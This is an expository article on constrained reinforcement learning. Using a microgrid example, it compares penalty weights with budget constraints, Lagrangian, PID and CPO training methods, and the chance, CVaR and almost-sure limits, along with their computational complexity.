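The linear program's solution is $x = 0.5$ for staying on the left, 0.25 for moving and 0.25 for being on the right. The balance conditions enclose a region whose corners are deterministic policies. Without a budget, at least one corner is always optimal. The budget cuts off part of the region, and the best remaining point can lie on the cut, between two corners. Szepesvári notes that each extra constraint adds at most one state in which an optimal policy has to randomise, so in a large problem with a few limits, the policy can still be deterministic in almost every state.

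The right value of $p$ also depends on how often the agent starts on the left. If that rises from 0.75 to 0.9 and the policy stays the same, the expected cost becomes $0.9 \times 1/3 - 0.1 = 0.2$, and the policy breaks a limit it used to meet exactly. In an ordinary decision problem, one policy can be best from every starting point, but a policy that meets a budget on average can exceed it when the mix of starting points changes. An operator should therefore check the budget again whenever conditions shift.

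### Why the ideal penalty can still fail

Now replace the limit with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost. The agent maximises

$$J(p, R) - \lambda J(p, c) = 1 - 0.5\lambda + 0.75\,p\,(\lambda - 1).$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, the last term falls as $p$ rises, so the best policy is to always move. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the best policy is to never move. At exactly 1, the term vanishes and every policy scores 0.5.

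| Policy on the left | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0.9 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| Stay two times in three | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Always stay | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.525 |

With the ideal weight, which is 1, the best penalised score is 0.5, the same as the best feasible reward. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proves that the two values also agree in a wider class of problems under suitable conditions, a property called the absence of a duality gap. But the ideal weight doesn't identify the right policy. Training with $\lambda = 1$ doesn't favour $p = 2/3$ over any other value of $p$, and many standard algorithms return a deterministic policy, which here is either infeasible or half as good. Szepesvári calls the belief that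 the right weights suffice "the scalarization fallacy".

In the microgrid example, the earlier careful policy has six minutes of shortage a year and the fuel-saving policy has 406. Suppose the fuel-saving policy burns 40,000 litres less. With a penalty of $w$ litres per minute of shortage, it scores higher if $400w < 40{,}000$, so the choice flips at 100 litres per minute. Raising the penalty from 99 to 101 cuts the village's yearly shortage from nearly seven hours to six minutes, but no weight makes the agent aim for ten minutes.

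An operator could reasonably object to running a power station on randomised decisions, and Szepesvári grants that such decisions are hard to defend when someone has to account for them. But penalties can also miss the best deterministic policy. Suppose a third policy loses nine minutes and uses 200 litres less than the careful one. It is the best of the three within a ten-minute limit. It beats the careful policy only if $3w < 200$, which means $w$ below about 67, and it beats the fuel-saving policy only if $w$ is above about 100. No weight satisfies both conditions, so tuning the weight cannot find this policy. The constrained problem is also difficult once we rule out randomness, because even checking whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly on all large problems.

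In a finite problem, a high enough penalty weight will enforce a firm limit on an expected cost, provided some policy can meet that limit. The weight makes the lowest-cost policies the best ones, and those policies meet the limit. But the agent may give up reward by being more careful than the limit requires, and in the two-state example it gives up half its reward this way.

Large penalty weights also make training harder. Yoo, Zavala and Lee (2020), in *A Dynamic Penalty Function Approach for Constraint-Handling in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a large penalty creates a sharp drop in the value function at the edge of the permitted region. A neural network fits such a drop poorly, which causes errors even in states well inside the limits. They tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a resting position without exceeding bounds on its position and speed. They trained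 100 agents for each type of penalty and counted those that stayed within every limit and achieved a low running cost.

With a fixed penalty of 20 for any breach, 82 agents kept the limits but only 42 also performed well. With a penalty of 20 times the size of the breach, 62 kept the limits and 48 also performed well. In the third group, the multiplier started at 0.05 and doubled each time the network's error settled, until it reached 20. In that group, 93 agents kept the limits and 83 also performed well. The second and third groups ended with the same penalty, so the difference comes from raising it gradually during training. This shows that a penalty can fail even when its final value is fine, but the test covered only one small problem with predictable motion. The gradual method also still needs someone to choose the final weight.

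### Is one reward always enough?

The two-state example bears on Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which Taha dates to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It holds that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. If the hypothesis is right, separate constraints are at best a convenience.

There are serious arguments for using a single reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities involved in intelligent behaviour, without giving each one its own specially designed goal, such as parsing for language or object recognition for perception. A single objective is simpler, and an agent that pursues it has to work out for itself how its abilities should fit together. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern also showed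 that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few plausible consistency rules behaves as if maximising the average of some number.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which rules are needed for the number to be a reward of the usual kind. They start from preferences over probability distributions of *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions. There are five rules:

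1. *Completeness*: the person can compare any two distributions, even if only to call them equally good.
2. *Transitivity*: preferences don't go round in circles.
3. *Independence*: if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble between A and C is at least as good as the same gamble between B and C.
4. *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
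5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same first step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a fixed discount for that step.

They prove that a reward for each step, with a discount that may vary from step to step, represents the preferences if and only if all five rules hold.

A limit on expected cost violates the third and fourth, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small example. The village example violates them too. With a ten-minute limit, the operator prefers the careful policy to the fuel-saving one, which is infeasible. Suppose the operator instead chooses between two gambles that both run the careful policy 99% of the time. In the remaining 1%, the first also runs the careful policy, while the second runs the fuel-saving one. The first gamble is therefore just the careful policy, which averages six minutes. The second is the coin toss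 from the first section, which averages exactly ten minutes. It is feasible and burns less fuel, so the operator now prefers it. Independence forbids this reversal because the 99% part is the same in both gambles.

Continuity fails because the limit is a strict cutoff. The ten-minute gamble is better than the careful policy, which is better than the fuel-saving one. But adding any further chance of the fuel-saving policy to the ten-minute gamble pushes it over the limit and makes it worse than the careful policy. No mix of the gamble and the fuel-saving policy is therefore exactly as good as the careful policy.

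*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that a designer can specify a task that no reward depending only on the current step will reproduce. The designer may specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, or as a ranking of policies or histories. Suppose an operator will accept either of two generators as long as the same one runs day and night, and the state records only whether it is day or night. If a reward makes it optimal to run the first generator throughout, and also optimal to run the second throughout, then either generator is optimal by day and either is optimal at night. Switching between them is therefore also optimal, which the operator wanted to rule out.

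Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. It computes the occupancy measures of the acceptable policies and of the policies that differ from them by one action, then uses a linear program to look for a reward that separates the two groups. In experiments on random tasks, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, they found tasks that no reward could express under nearly every setting they tried. They also prove that a task may be expressible in each of two environments but not by one reward that works in both, so a single reward function may not work for every village.

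The generator problem is easy to fix by recording in the state which generator ran last, so that a reward can penalise switching. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the fifth rule and cite later work by Abel and others that fixes it this way. Expanding the state like this doesn't restore independence, so the problem with a limit on an average is harder to fix.

*The Reward Hypothesis is False* (Skalse and Abate) argues that multi-objective and risk-averse tasks refute the hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among three dogmas that have shaped the field, but credits each with an important role. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that several rewards used together can characterise any set of deterministic policies, which a single reward can't do. Bowling and colleagues answer that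 gaining this extra power always means breaking at least one of the five rules, so a defender of the hypothesis can call the resulting preferences irrational instead of conceding that rewards are inadequate.

Which side is right depends on what the limit represents. If the ten minutes are a rough measure of the harm shortages do, it is reasonable to require independence, because the eleventh minute does about as much harm as the tenth and a sharp cutoff misrepresents that. The operator should then work out a penalty for each minute of shortage. If the ten minutes come from a licence, the cutoff is part of the operator's situation, and a reward that omits it describes a different problem.

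Even if the reward hypothesis were true, it would give a designer little help. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, observe that a suitable reward always exists for reproducing a particular deterministic policy, since the designer can give 1 when the agent does what that policy would do and −1 otherwise. But the designer would need to have the policy already to write that reward.

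### Training with an adjustable price

The linear program is of no use when the state includes a battery, 48 hours of generator history and a wind forecast, because there are far too many combinations to list. The usual alternative keeps the penalty but lets its weight move during training. The moving weight is the *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$, and the combined objective is the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi, R) - \lambda\,\big(J(\pi, c) - d\big).$$

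The policy should make this as large as possible and $\lambda \ge 0$ as small as possible. If a policy exceeds its budget, $\lambda$ can grow without limit and drive the objective towards minus infinity, so the best policy under this contest is the best feasible one. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Run the current policy and record its reward and cost.
2. Adjust the policy a little to increase its return on the combined reward $R - \lambda c$. Any standard method that improves a policy in small steps will do.
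3. Change the multiplier in proportion to the excess cost, without letting it go below zero:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J(\pi, c) - d)\big).$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.05, a policy that loses 40 minutes against a budget of ten raises the multiplier by 1.5 litres per minute, and one that loses four minutes lowers it by 0.3. Singh and colleagues describe the multipliers as the prices of violating the constraints. The final multiplier is worth reporting because it shows the operator how much fuel it takes to avoid one more minute of blackout. In the village with 40,000 litres at stake, it settles at 100 litres per minute. An operator who would burn 87,600 litres to avoid one twenty-minute blackout values a minute at 4,380 litres, and should conclude that the ten-minute limit is far too loose.

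Tight limits tend to have high prices. Let $\tilde\pi$ be a policy with the lowest possible cost, and let $\zeta$ be the Slater constant, which is how far that cost lies below the budget. If there is no duality gap, the best feasible return $J^*$ is the highest value of the Lagrangian at the ideal multiplier $\lambda^*$, so $\tilde\pi$ can't beat it there:

$$J^* \ge J(\tilde\pi, R) + \lambda^* \zeta, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \lambda^* \le \frac{J^* - J(\tilde\pi, R)}{\zeta}.$$

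In the two-state example, always staying has a gap of 0.25 and a reward of 0.25, so the bound is $0.25/0.25 = 1$, which equals the ideal multiplier. Halving the gap can double the multiplier training has to find, and large multipliers bring back the cliffs that Yoo and colleagues found hard to learn.

Alternating updates can cycle without settling on the right policy, a well-known weakness that the same example shows. Suppose the policy moves all the way to its new best response after every change in the multiplier, whose step size is 0.1. At $\lambda = 0.98$ the agent always moves, which puts it 0.5 above the limit, so the multiplier rises to 1.03. The agent then never moves, which puts it 0.25 below the limit, so the multiplier falls to 1.005 and, after another round without moving, back to 0.98. Over each cycle the agent moves in one round out of three, which is the right proportion, but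 no single round has the right policy. Deploying the latest policy when training stops therefore gives either an agent that breaches the limit or one that never moves.

Szepesvári attributes the oscillation to the relative speed of the policy and multiplier updates. He says nearly all papers that use two speeds update the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly, which leaves the policy jumping between extremes. He proposes updating the multiplier quickly and the policy slowly instead. In his simulation with one state and two actions, whichever of the two he updated slowly converged, and the other did not. He says he has not seen a complete analysis of his proposal, and he finds it worrying that oscillation remains in such a simple problem.

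Control engineers recognise the problem. Let both updates take small steps in the two-state example, with speeds $a$ for the policy and $b$ for the multiplier:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 0.75\,a\,(\lambda - 1), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = b\,(0.5 - 0.75p).$$

If $v = p - 2/3$ is the policy's distance from the optimum, differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\frac{d^2v}{dt^2} = -0.5625\,ab\,v,$$

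which is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. It swings past the right answer forever.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, add the friction. The ordinary update sums all past excess costs, which engineers call integral control. Thermostats and cruise controls usually combine it with a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the excess is changing. With $\Delta = J(\pi,c) - d$, the multiplier becomes

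$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I \sum \Delta + K_D\,(\text{recent rise in cost})\Big).$$

In the spring equation, the proportional term adds $-0.5625\,a\,K_P\,dv/dt$ to the right-hand side. This opposes the motion like friction, so the oscillations die out. The derivative term raises the penalty weight while the constrained quantity is still rising toward the limit. The method requires choosing three gains, whereas the ordinary update needs only one step size. Because real training is noisier than a spring, the method reduces oscillation but doesn't guarantee that any given policy will stay within the limit.

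The multiplier can also keep growing when a constraint is impossible to meet. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a video-game character to navigate an arena under an impossible constraint, never touching the ground, for 7.5 million steps. They then replaced it with a feasible constraint for another 2.5 million. The ordinary multiplier grew throughout the first phase until learning broke down and performance collapsed. They fixed this by normalizing the multipliers and the main reward's weight so that together they always sum to one. An operator who sets a limit that the plant can't meet will see the same growth, so a multiplier that keeps rising is a sign that the limit may be infeasible.

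*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) analyses a method for large problems that updates the policy and the multiplier together. If the system keeps revisiting all its states, the total lost reward and the total constraint violation over $T$ steps both grow no faster than about $T^{4/5}$. The bound on the average violation per step therefore shrinks like $T^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as much experience. Methods that build an explicit model of the environment have much better theoretical guarantees, including no constraint violation, but they need too much memory for large problems.

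### Limiting each step of learning

An adjustable penalty lets the policy break its limits during training, sometimes badly, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a working plant. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method, CPO, that aims to keep every intermediate policy within its limits.

CPO starts from a feasible policy. For each state and action, it estimates how much the action would raise or lower reward and cost compared with what the policy usually does. It then looks for the new policy that most increases the estimated reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit and staying inside a *trust region*, meaning that its action probabilities differ from the old ones by at most a small amount $\delta$ on average. The trust region is needed because the estimates come from states the old policy visits, so they are reliable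 only for policies that behave similarly. CPO recalculates the multiplier for the limit at every update instead of building on its previous value.

The theory bounds how far an update can overshoot. If the old policy is feasible and CPO solves its problem exactly, the new policy satisfies, with cost measured as a discounted average per step,

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}, c) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon,$$

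where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any state. This doesn't promise that the limit will hold. It promises that a breach will be small if $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are. With $\delta = 0.01$ and the microgrid's $\gamma = 0.999$, the factor in front of $\varepsilon$ is about 141. The share of minutes with a shortage can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is empty unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.007. A single state in which the update adds one minute of expected shortage is enough to make it useless.

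In practice the guarantee is weaker still. With a neural network, CPO replaces the exact problem with linear approximations to the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation to the trust region, all estimated from samples. An update can therefore push the policy over the cost limit, in which case a recovery step ignores the reward and reduces the cost until the policy is back within the limit. The trust region makes large jumps less likely, but CPO doesn't guarantee that every policy it produces will satisfy the constraint. Yoo and colleagues add that such methods work only with algorithms that adjust a policy directly, whereas a penalty works with any algorithm.

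Work published in 2026 defines more precisely what these methods should aim for. Fan and colleagues' theorem gives a simple check on a trained agent in a finite problem. If the ten-minute budget rules out the unconstrained optimum, an agent that loses only four minutes could have earned more reward, although an operator may welcome the margin. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* treats strict feasibility as a separate target. A common way to reach it is to train against a tighter budget, such as 9.5 minutes, so that learning errors don't push the shortage past ten. This works if the plant can keep the shortage well below ten minutes. If the lowest it can achieve is nine, the half-minute margin takes up half of the one minute the agent had to work with.

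### Stating behaviour as thresholds

The mathematical arguments so far favour constraints, but the practical case depends on whether people find limits easier to write down than weights. Roy and colleagues tested this with their video-game character, which had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time.

The researchers first tried penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, all seven weights met it, and many gave good performance. With the marker and lava requirements, two of the 49 combinations met both and reached the goal well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations met them all and reached the goal well. An engineer would use a better search method than a grid, and a finer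 grid might have found weights that worked. Still, each new requirement multiplies the number of combinations by seven, and each combination requires a full training run of three million steps.

Roy and colleagues instead use a cost that is 1 whenever the agent shows a particular behaviour and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of time the agent spends on that behaviour, so the threshold is a percentage. They admit that thresholds for other kinds of cost can be hard to choose, and cite researchers who had to train an unconstrained agent first to see what range of costs was normal. Using percentages avoids this difficulty and also a problem with bonuses and penalties. A bonus at every step may lead the agent to put off finishing, while a penalty at every step may lead it to end the episode as soon as it can.

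The method met each requirement when the designers imposed it alone. With five at once, the agent kept within all the limits but stopped trying to reach the goal. The designers solved this by adding a requirement that the agent reach the goal in 99% of episodes. That requirement's multiplier strengthened the main reward while the agent was still looking for a policy that satisfied the constraints. Agents then met all five requirements and completed the task, and a similar agent handled four requirements in a larger world after up to 50 million steps. The designers could therefore set thresholds instead of searching for reward weights, but they had to add the success requirement to keep the agent pursuing its goal under several constraints.

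Laidlaw and colleagues object, with good reason, that constraints only move the design problem elsewhere. The designer still decides which behaviours to limit, and an agent can exploit any that are left out. Like a penalty, a constraint also depends on the signal it uses. If it counts minutes of shortage, the agent can stay within a ten-minute limit by making each shortage deeper. A constraint also gives the agent no incentive to stay below the limit, so it will use the tenth minute to save a single litre of fuel.

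Thresholds are often easier to choose than weights, so the objection doesn't settle the matter. An operator can compare ten minutes of shortage a year with last year's log, a licence or a neighbouring village, but nobody keeps records in litres of fuel per minute of shortage. The threshold also keeps its meaning when conditions change. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 75 litres a minute, and the fuel-saving policy saves 40,000 litres. The agent would abandon that policy only if the penalty were above 100 litres a minute, so the village has 406 minutes of shortage. If cheaper wind power halves the saving to 20,000 litres, the switching point falls to 50, and the same penalty now produces six minutes of shortage, even though the operator's view of shortages hasn't changed. A ten-minute constraint would have stayed at ten minutes, and only the penalty needed to meet it would have changed.

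A weighted penalty is the better choice for quantities that have a price and that the operator always wants less of, such as fuel, battery wear or generator starts. Any budget for these would be arbitrary, and the agent would have no incentive to go below it. A penalty is also safer when nobody knows what the plant can achieve, because it still produces the least bad policy. If a constraint's threshold is impossible to meet, its Lagrange multiplier keeps growing. An operator who still wants a constraint can run the base policy first and use the level it reaches as the budget, which is feasible as long as that level is measured accurately.

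Many operators will want both a penalty and a constraint. A ten-minute constraint can represent the licence condition, while a modest penalty per minute in the reward gives the agent a reason to avoid shortages that are cheap to prevent. The penalty doesn't have to be exactly right, because the constraint still limits shortages if the penalty is too low. But both apply to an average, so they don't control how the shortages cluster.

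## What should a constraint promise when outcomes are random?

Suppose one policy leaves the village 1 kWh short every day, which is about twelve seconds of demand at 300 kW. Another policy meets all demand on 99 days out of 100 and falls 100 kWh short on the remaining day, the same shortage as in the earlier twenty-minute blackout. Both have an expected shortage of 1 kWh a day, so a limit on the average can't distinguish them, as with the earlier coin toss between policies. An operator who would accept only the first policy has to limit something other than the average.

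### Four kinds of limit

Let $C$ be the total cost over some period, here the energy not supplied in a day. Four kinds of limit are common:

- An *expected-cost limit* requires $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$.
- A *chance constraint* limits the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold: $\mathbb{P}(C > d) \le \delta$.
- A limit on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) requires the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes to be at most $d$.
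- An *almost-sure* limit requires $\mathbb{P}(C \le d) = 1$. "Almost surely" is the mathematicians' phrase for "with probability one".

| Measure of daily shortage | 1 kWh every day | 100 kWh on 1% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shortage | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of more than 10 kWh | 0 | 1% |
| CVaR, worst 5% of days | 1 | 20 |
| Smallest limit that holds with probability one | 1 | 100 |

The figure of 20 comes from averaging the worst five days in a hundred, one of which loses 100 kWh and four of which lose nothing. An equivalent formula, which is easier to optimise, is

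$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\nu \Big\{ \nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ C-\nu)\big] \Big\}.$$

For the second policy the minimum is at $\nu = 0$, which gives $1/0.05 = 20$.

At the same $d$, an almost-sure limit implies the CVaR limit, which in turn limits both the expected cost and the probability of exceeding $d$. The expected cost is at most $d$ because the average cost over the worst days is at least the average over all days. The probability of exceeding $d$ is at most $\alpha$ because otherwise the worst fraction $\alpha$ of days would all have costs above $d$, and so would their average. None of these implications holds in reverse.

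An expected-cost limit can still bound the probability of a violation if the designer chooses a suitable cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the steps a robot spends in unsafe states. If the expected count is at most $\delta$, the probability of entering an unsafe state is also at most $\delta$, because every run that enters one has a count of at least one. However, this limit can rule out policies that meet the probability target. For example, suppose $\delta$ is 1% and a policy spends 20 minutes in unsafe states on one day in 200. Its daily probability of entering an unsafe state is only 0.5%, but its expected count is 0.1 unsafe minutes per day, which exceeds the limit of 0.01.

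Chance constraints ignore the size of a violation. If the second policy's shortage on its bad day were 10,000 kWh, its probability of exceeding 10 kWh would still be 1%. Once the day's shortage has passed 10 kWh, further shortage doesn't affect the constraint, so an agent that can observe this has an incentive to stop burning fuel until midnight. CVaR responds to the size of the shortage on bad days, but it depends heavily on $\alpha$. For the second policy, it is 10 kWh over the worst 10% of days and 100 kWh over the worst 1%.

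The period a limit covers matters as much as the type of limit. If bad days are independent, a 1% chance of one each day gives a 97% chance ($1 - 0.99^{365}$) of at least one each year. An operator who asks for 99% reliability without naming a period could therefore get either a 1% or a 97% chance of a bad day each year.

The right choice depends on how the harm arises. An average suits fuel and wear, where good days offset bad ones. A chance constraint suits a licence based on the number of days the supply fails, while CVaR suits harm that grows with the length of a blackout. An almost-sure limit suits a fixed stock, such as the diesel in the village's tank, which has to last until the next delivery whatever the weather.

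### How discounting can empty a limit

Constrained methods commonly discount costs as well as rewards, which can leave a limit with almost no meaning. Take a task of 1,000 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of 1 for each violation. One policy breaks the rule on a random 0.5% of steps, so it commits five violations on average, spread evenly over the run. Its expected discounted cost is

$$0.005 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{1000}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 0.5.$$

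Another policy behaves perfectly for 500 steps and then breaks the rule at every step until the end. Its discounted cost is

$$\frac{0.99^{500} - 0.99^{1000}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 0.65.$$

Both policies are within a budget of 0.7, although the second commits a hundred times as many violations. From the halfway point on, a violation counts for less than 1% as much as one at the start. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, their costs would be about 4.8 and 464, and no sensible budget would allow both.

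The microgrid's $\gamma$ of 0.999 per minute puts 76% of the total weight on the first day, so an operator who wrote the yearly shortage limit as a discounted cost would mostly be limiting shortages on the day the controller was switched on.

Discounting also weakens the link between expected counts and probabilities. In a one-day episode of 1,440 minutes, an unsafe final minute counts for only 0.24. If the designer spreads the allowance $\delta$ evenly over the minutes and then discounts everything, the probability of an unsafe day can reach about $2.2\,\delta$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* corrects this, in effect, by capping the discounted count at $\delta\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the last step. Here that cap is 24% of the original allowance, so the exact guarantee requires much more caution. When an episode has a fixed end, it is simpler not to discount the safety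 cost.

### Averages over starting states

In the two-state example, a policy exceeded its budget when the mix of starting states changed. Even with a fixed mix, a policy can meet its budget on average and still exceed it from a particular starting state. Suppose the village starts 90% of its weeks in ordinary weather and 10% in a cold, windless spell, and the budget is ten minutes of shortage a week. A policy that loses two minutes in an ordinary week and 82 minutes in a cold one meets the budget on average, since $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 82 = 10$, but the expected shortage in a week that starts cold is more than eight times the limit.

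When a constraint limits only the average cost, trained agents do offset costly runs with safe ones. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum, where doing the task well tended to incur safety cost. CPO and a Lagrangian method both met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others, and a few of their runs resembled those of an unconstrained agent. The variation between runs came from the starting positions, so this can happen even when the system itself moves predictably.

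One remedy is to require the limit to hold from every state. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2023), in *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning*, tried this for deterministic policies with a limit on the probability of reaching a forbidden state, and found that learning can become unstable. Whether an action is safe depends on what the agent does next. Draining the battery tonight may be safe if the agent conserves charge from tomorrow, but unsafe if it drains the battery every night. An algorithm that checks each action by assuming the agent will then follow its current policy can therefore keep switching between the two. While the current policy conserves charge, draining looks safe, so the algorithm adopts it. The new policy drains the battery every night and breaks the limit, so the algorithm returns to conserving charge, and the cycle repeats.

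One fix is to keep every earlier verdict on an action and reject the action if it has ever failed. In their small example, this settles on the safe action from the third round. But an algorithm that learns from experience bases its first verdicts on nearly random estimates, and this rule keeps the resulting mistakes. Their later method is provably stable but produces overcautious policies, so they also propose a looser version that works in their tests but has no proof of stability.

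### Showing the agent what is left of its budget

A more basic difficulty for an agent with a limit on its total cost is that the ordinary state doesn't include how much of the limit it has used. Suppose the village must not lose more than ten minutes of supply in a year. On a windy evening in November, the sensible plan depends on whether it has already lost nine minutes or none, but an ordinary policy has to treat both cases the same way if the battery, wind and demand are the same.

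This doesn't matter for an expected-cost limit, as the linear program showed, but it matters for limits on the distribution of the total. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) therefore lets the policy depend on a summary of the run so far as well as on the current state.

Sootla and colleagues add one number to the state, the remaining budget $z$. It starts at $z_0 = d$ and, without discounting, falls by the cost of each step:

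$$z_{t+1} = z_t - c(s_t, a_t).$$

They then change the reward so that the agent gets its usual reward while $z_t \ge 0$ and $-n$ at every step once $z_t$ is negative, where $n$ is a large number. The resulting decision problem has no separate constraint, so any standard algorithm can train on it. The name Sauté is short for "safety augmented".

The method relies on costs never being negative. Once the total exceeds the limit, it can't fall back below it, so keeping the final total within $d$ is the same as keeping $z$ at or above zero at every step. If $n$ were infinite, any chance of exceeding the limit would make the expected reward minus infinity. A policy with a finite expected reward must therefore keep to the limit with probability one, and Sootla and colleagues prove that the best such policy also solves the almost-sure problem. They also prove that the optimal value approaches its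 value for infinite $n$ as $n$ grows, but in practice $n$ has to be finite, so a trained agent only approximates the guarantee.

Each agent was trained five times, and every trained policy was tested on 100 runs. On a pendulum swing-up task, three standard algorithms modified this way kept every run within the budget, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO exceeded it in some runs. The difference is clear, though a few hundred runs without a violation can't establish that the probability of staying within the budget is exactly one.

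Two further tests show the effects of separate parts of the method. When the remaining budget was hidden but the penalty kept, the double-pendulum agent left much of its budget unspent and did its task considerably worse, because it couldn't tell when it was close to the limit and so was always cautious. In the other test, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but the number rose again when $n$ was 10,000 or more, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems in training.

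Because the budget is the starting value of $z$, one agent can handle several limits. Sootla and colleagues trained agents with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100. These agents kept to limits of 40 and 80 better than agents trained only with a budget of 60. A utility could tighten the limit for one village without retraining the agent.

The method learns more slowly with each extra constraint, because each one adds a number to the state. It also does nothing to prevent violations during training, although *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports that adjusting the starting budget as training proceeds can reduce them. Once the budget is used up, the penalty is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent has no incentive to limit further damage. An operator would want the base policy to take over at that point.

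### Which limits a computer can solve

Even when the states are few enough to list and the transition probabilities are known, some kinds of limit are much harder to compute with than others. A problem is usually called tractable if it can be solved in *polynomial time*, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| Limit on total cost | Random policies | Deterministic policies |
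|---|---|---|
| One expected cost | Exact in polynomial time | NP-hard, but a near-best policy within budget is possible |
| Several expected costs | Exact in polynomial time | NP-hard even to find a feasible policy; possible with a small overspend |
| Chance constraint | NP-hard; possible with a small overspend | NP-hard; possible with a small overspend |
| One almost-sure limit | NP-hard; possible with a small overspend | NP-hard, but a near-best policy within budget is possible |

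The exact results come from the linear program for expected costs. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the method for finding near-best deterministic policies under a single expected-cost or almost-sure limit. It also covers *anytime* limits, which must hold at every moment. These differ from a limit on the final total when costs can be negative, as when a vehicle refuels. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already shown that even roughly approximating the best policy under anytime limits is NP-hard in general, and that the problem becomes tractable if the policy may exceed the limit slightly.

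*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, ICML 2025) gave the first polynomial-time method of any kind for chance constraints. For any tolerance $\epsilon$, the algorithm finds a policy whose expected reward is at least that of the best feasible policy and which violates the constraint by at most $\epsilon$. For a chance constraint, the total then exceeds $d + \epsilon$ with probability at most $\delta + \epsilon$. The algorithm can also handle several types of limit at once, such as limits on a vehicle's fuel at every moment, its expected emissions and its probability of excessive wear.

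The agent allocates its budget in advance across the possible outcomes. Suppose tonight's expected shortage must not exceed ten minutes, and the evening will be calm with probability 0.8 and stormy with probability 0.2. The agent can allot five minutes to the calm branch and 30 to the stormy one, since $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 30 = 10$. In each branch, it then divides that allotment among whatever can happen next. Under an almost-sure limit, no branch may get more than ten minutes, however unlikely it is. Under a chance constraint, the agent tracks the shortage so far and divides the permitted probability of failure, rather than the minutes, among the branches.

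Choosing the best division is as hard as the knapsack problem, the NP-hard task of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. McMahan avoids this difficulty by rounding the allotments to a coarse grid, which causes the small overshoot. The tighter training budget described earlier can offset it if the plant has enough slack.

The result requires a fixed number of constraints and costs that aren't astronomically large. McMahan proves that if the number of constraints grows with the problem, even an approximately feasible policy is NP-hard to find. Even with one constraint, the polynomial bound on running time grows with the seventh power of the number of steps and the sixth power of the number of states. For a day of 1,440 one-minute steps, the first factor alone is about $10^{22}$. The theorem settles a question open for more than a decade, but the algorithm is impractical for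 running a microgrid.

What a CVaR constraint promises depends on whether it applies to the cost of each step or to the total cost. Haskell and Jain (2012), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, show that limits on the tail of the per-step reward or cost can go straight into the linear program. For instance, the average amount by which a minute's shortage exceeds 50 kW is a weighted sum over the occupancy measure, just like the average shortage. Such a limit controls how deep shortages are, but it doesn't distinguish deep shortages spread over many days from those that all fall on one day. For the CVaR of the total cost, Haskell and Jain cite earlier work that argues this approach doesn't apply and uses an iterative algorithm instead.

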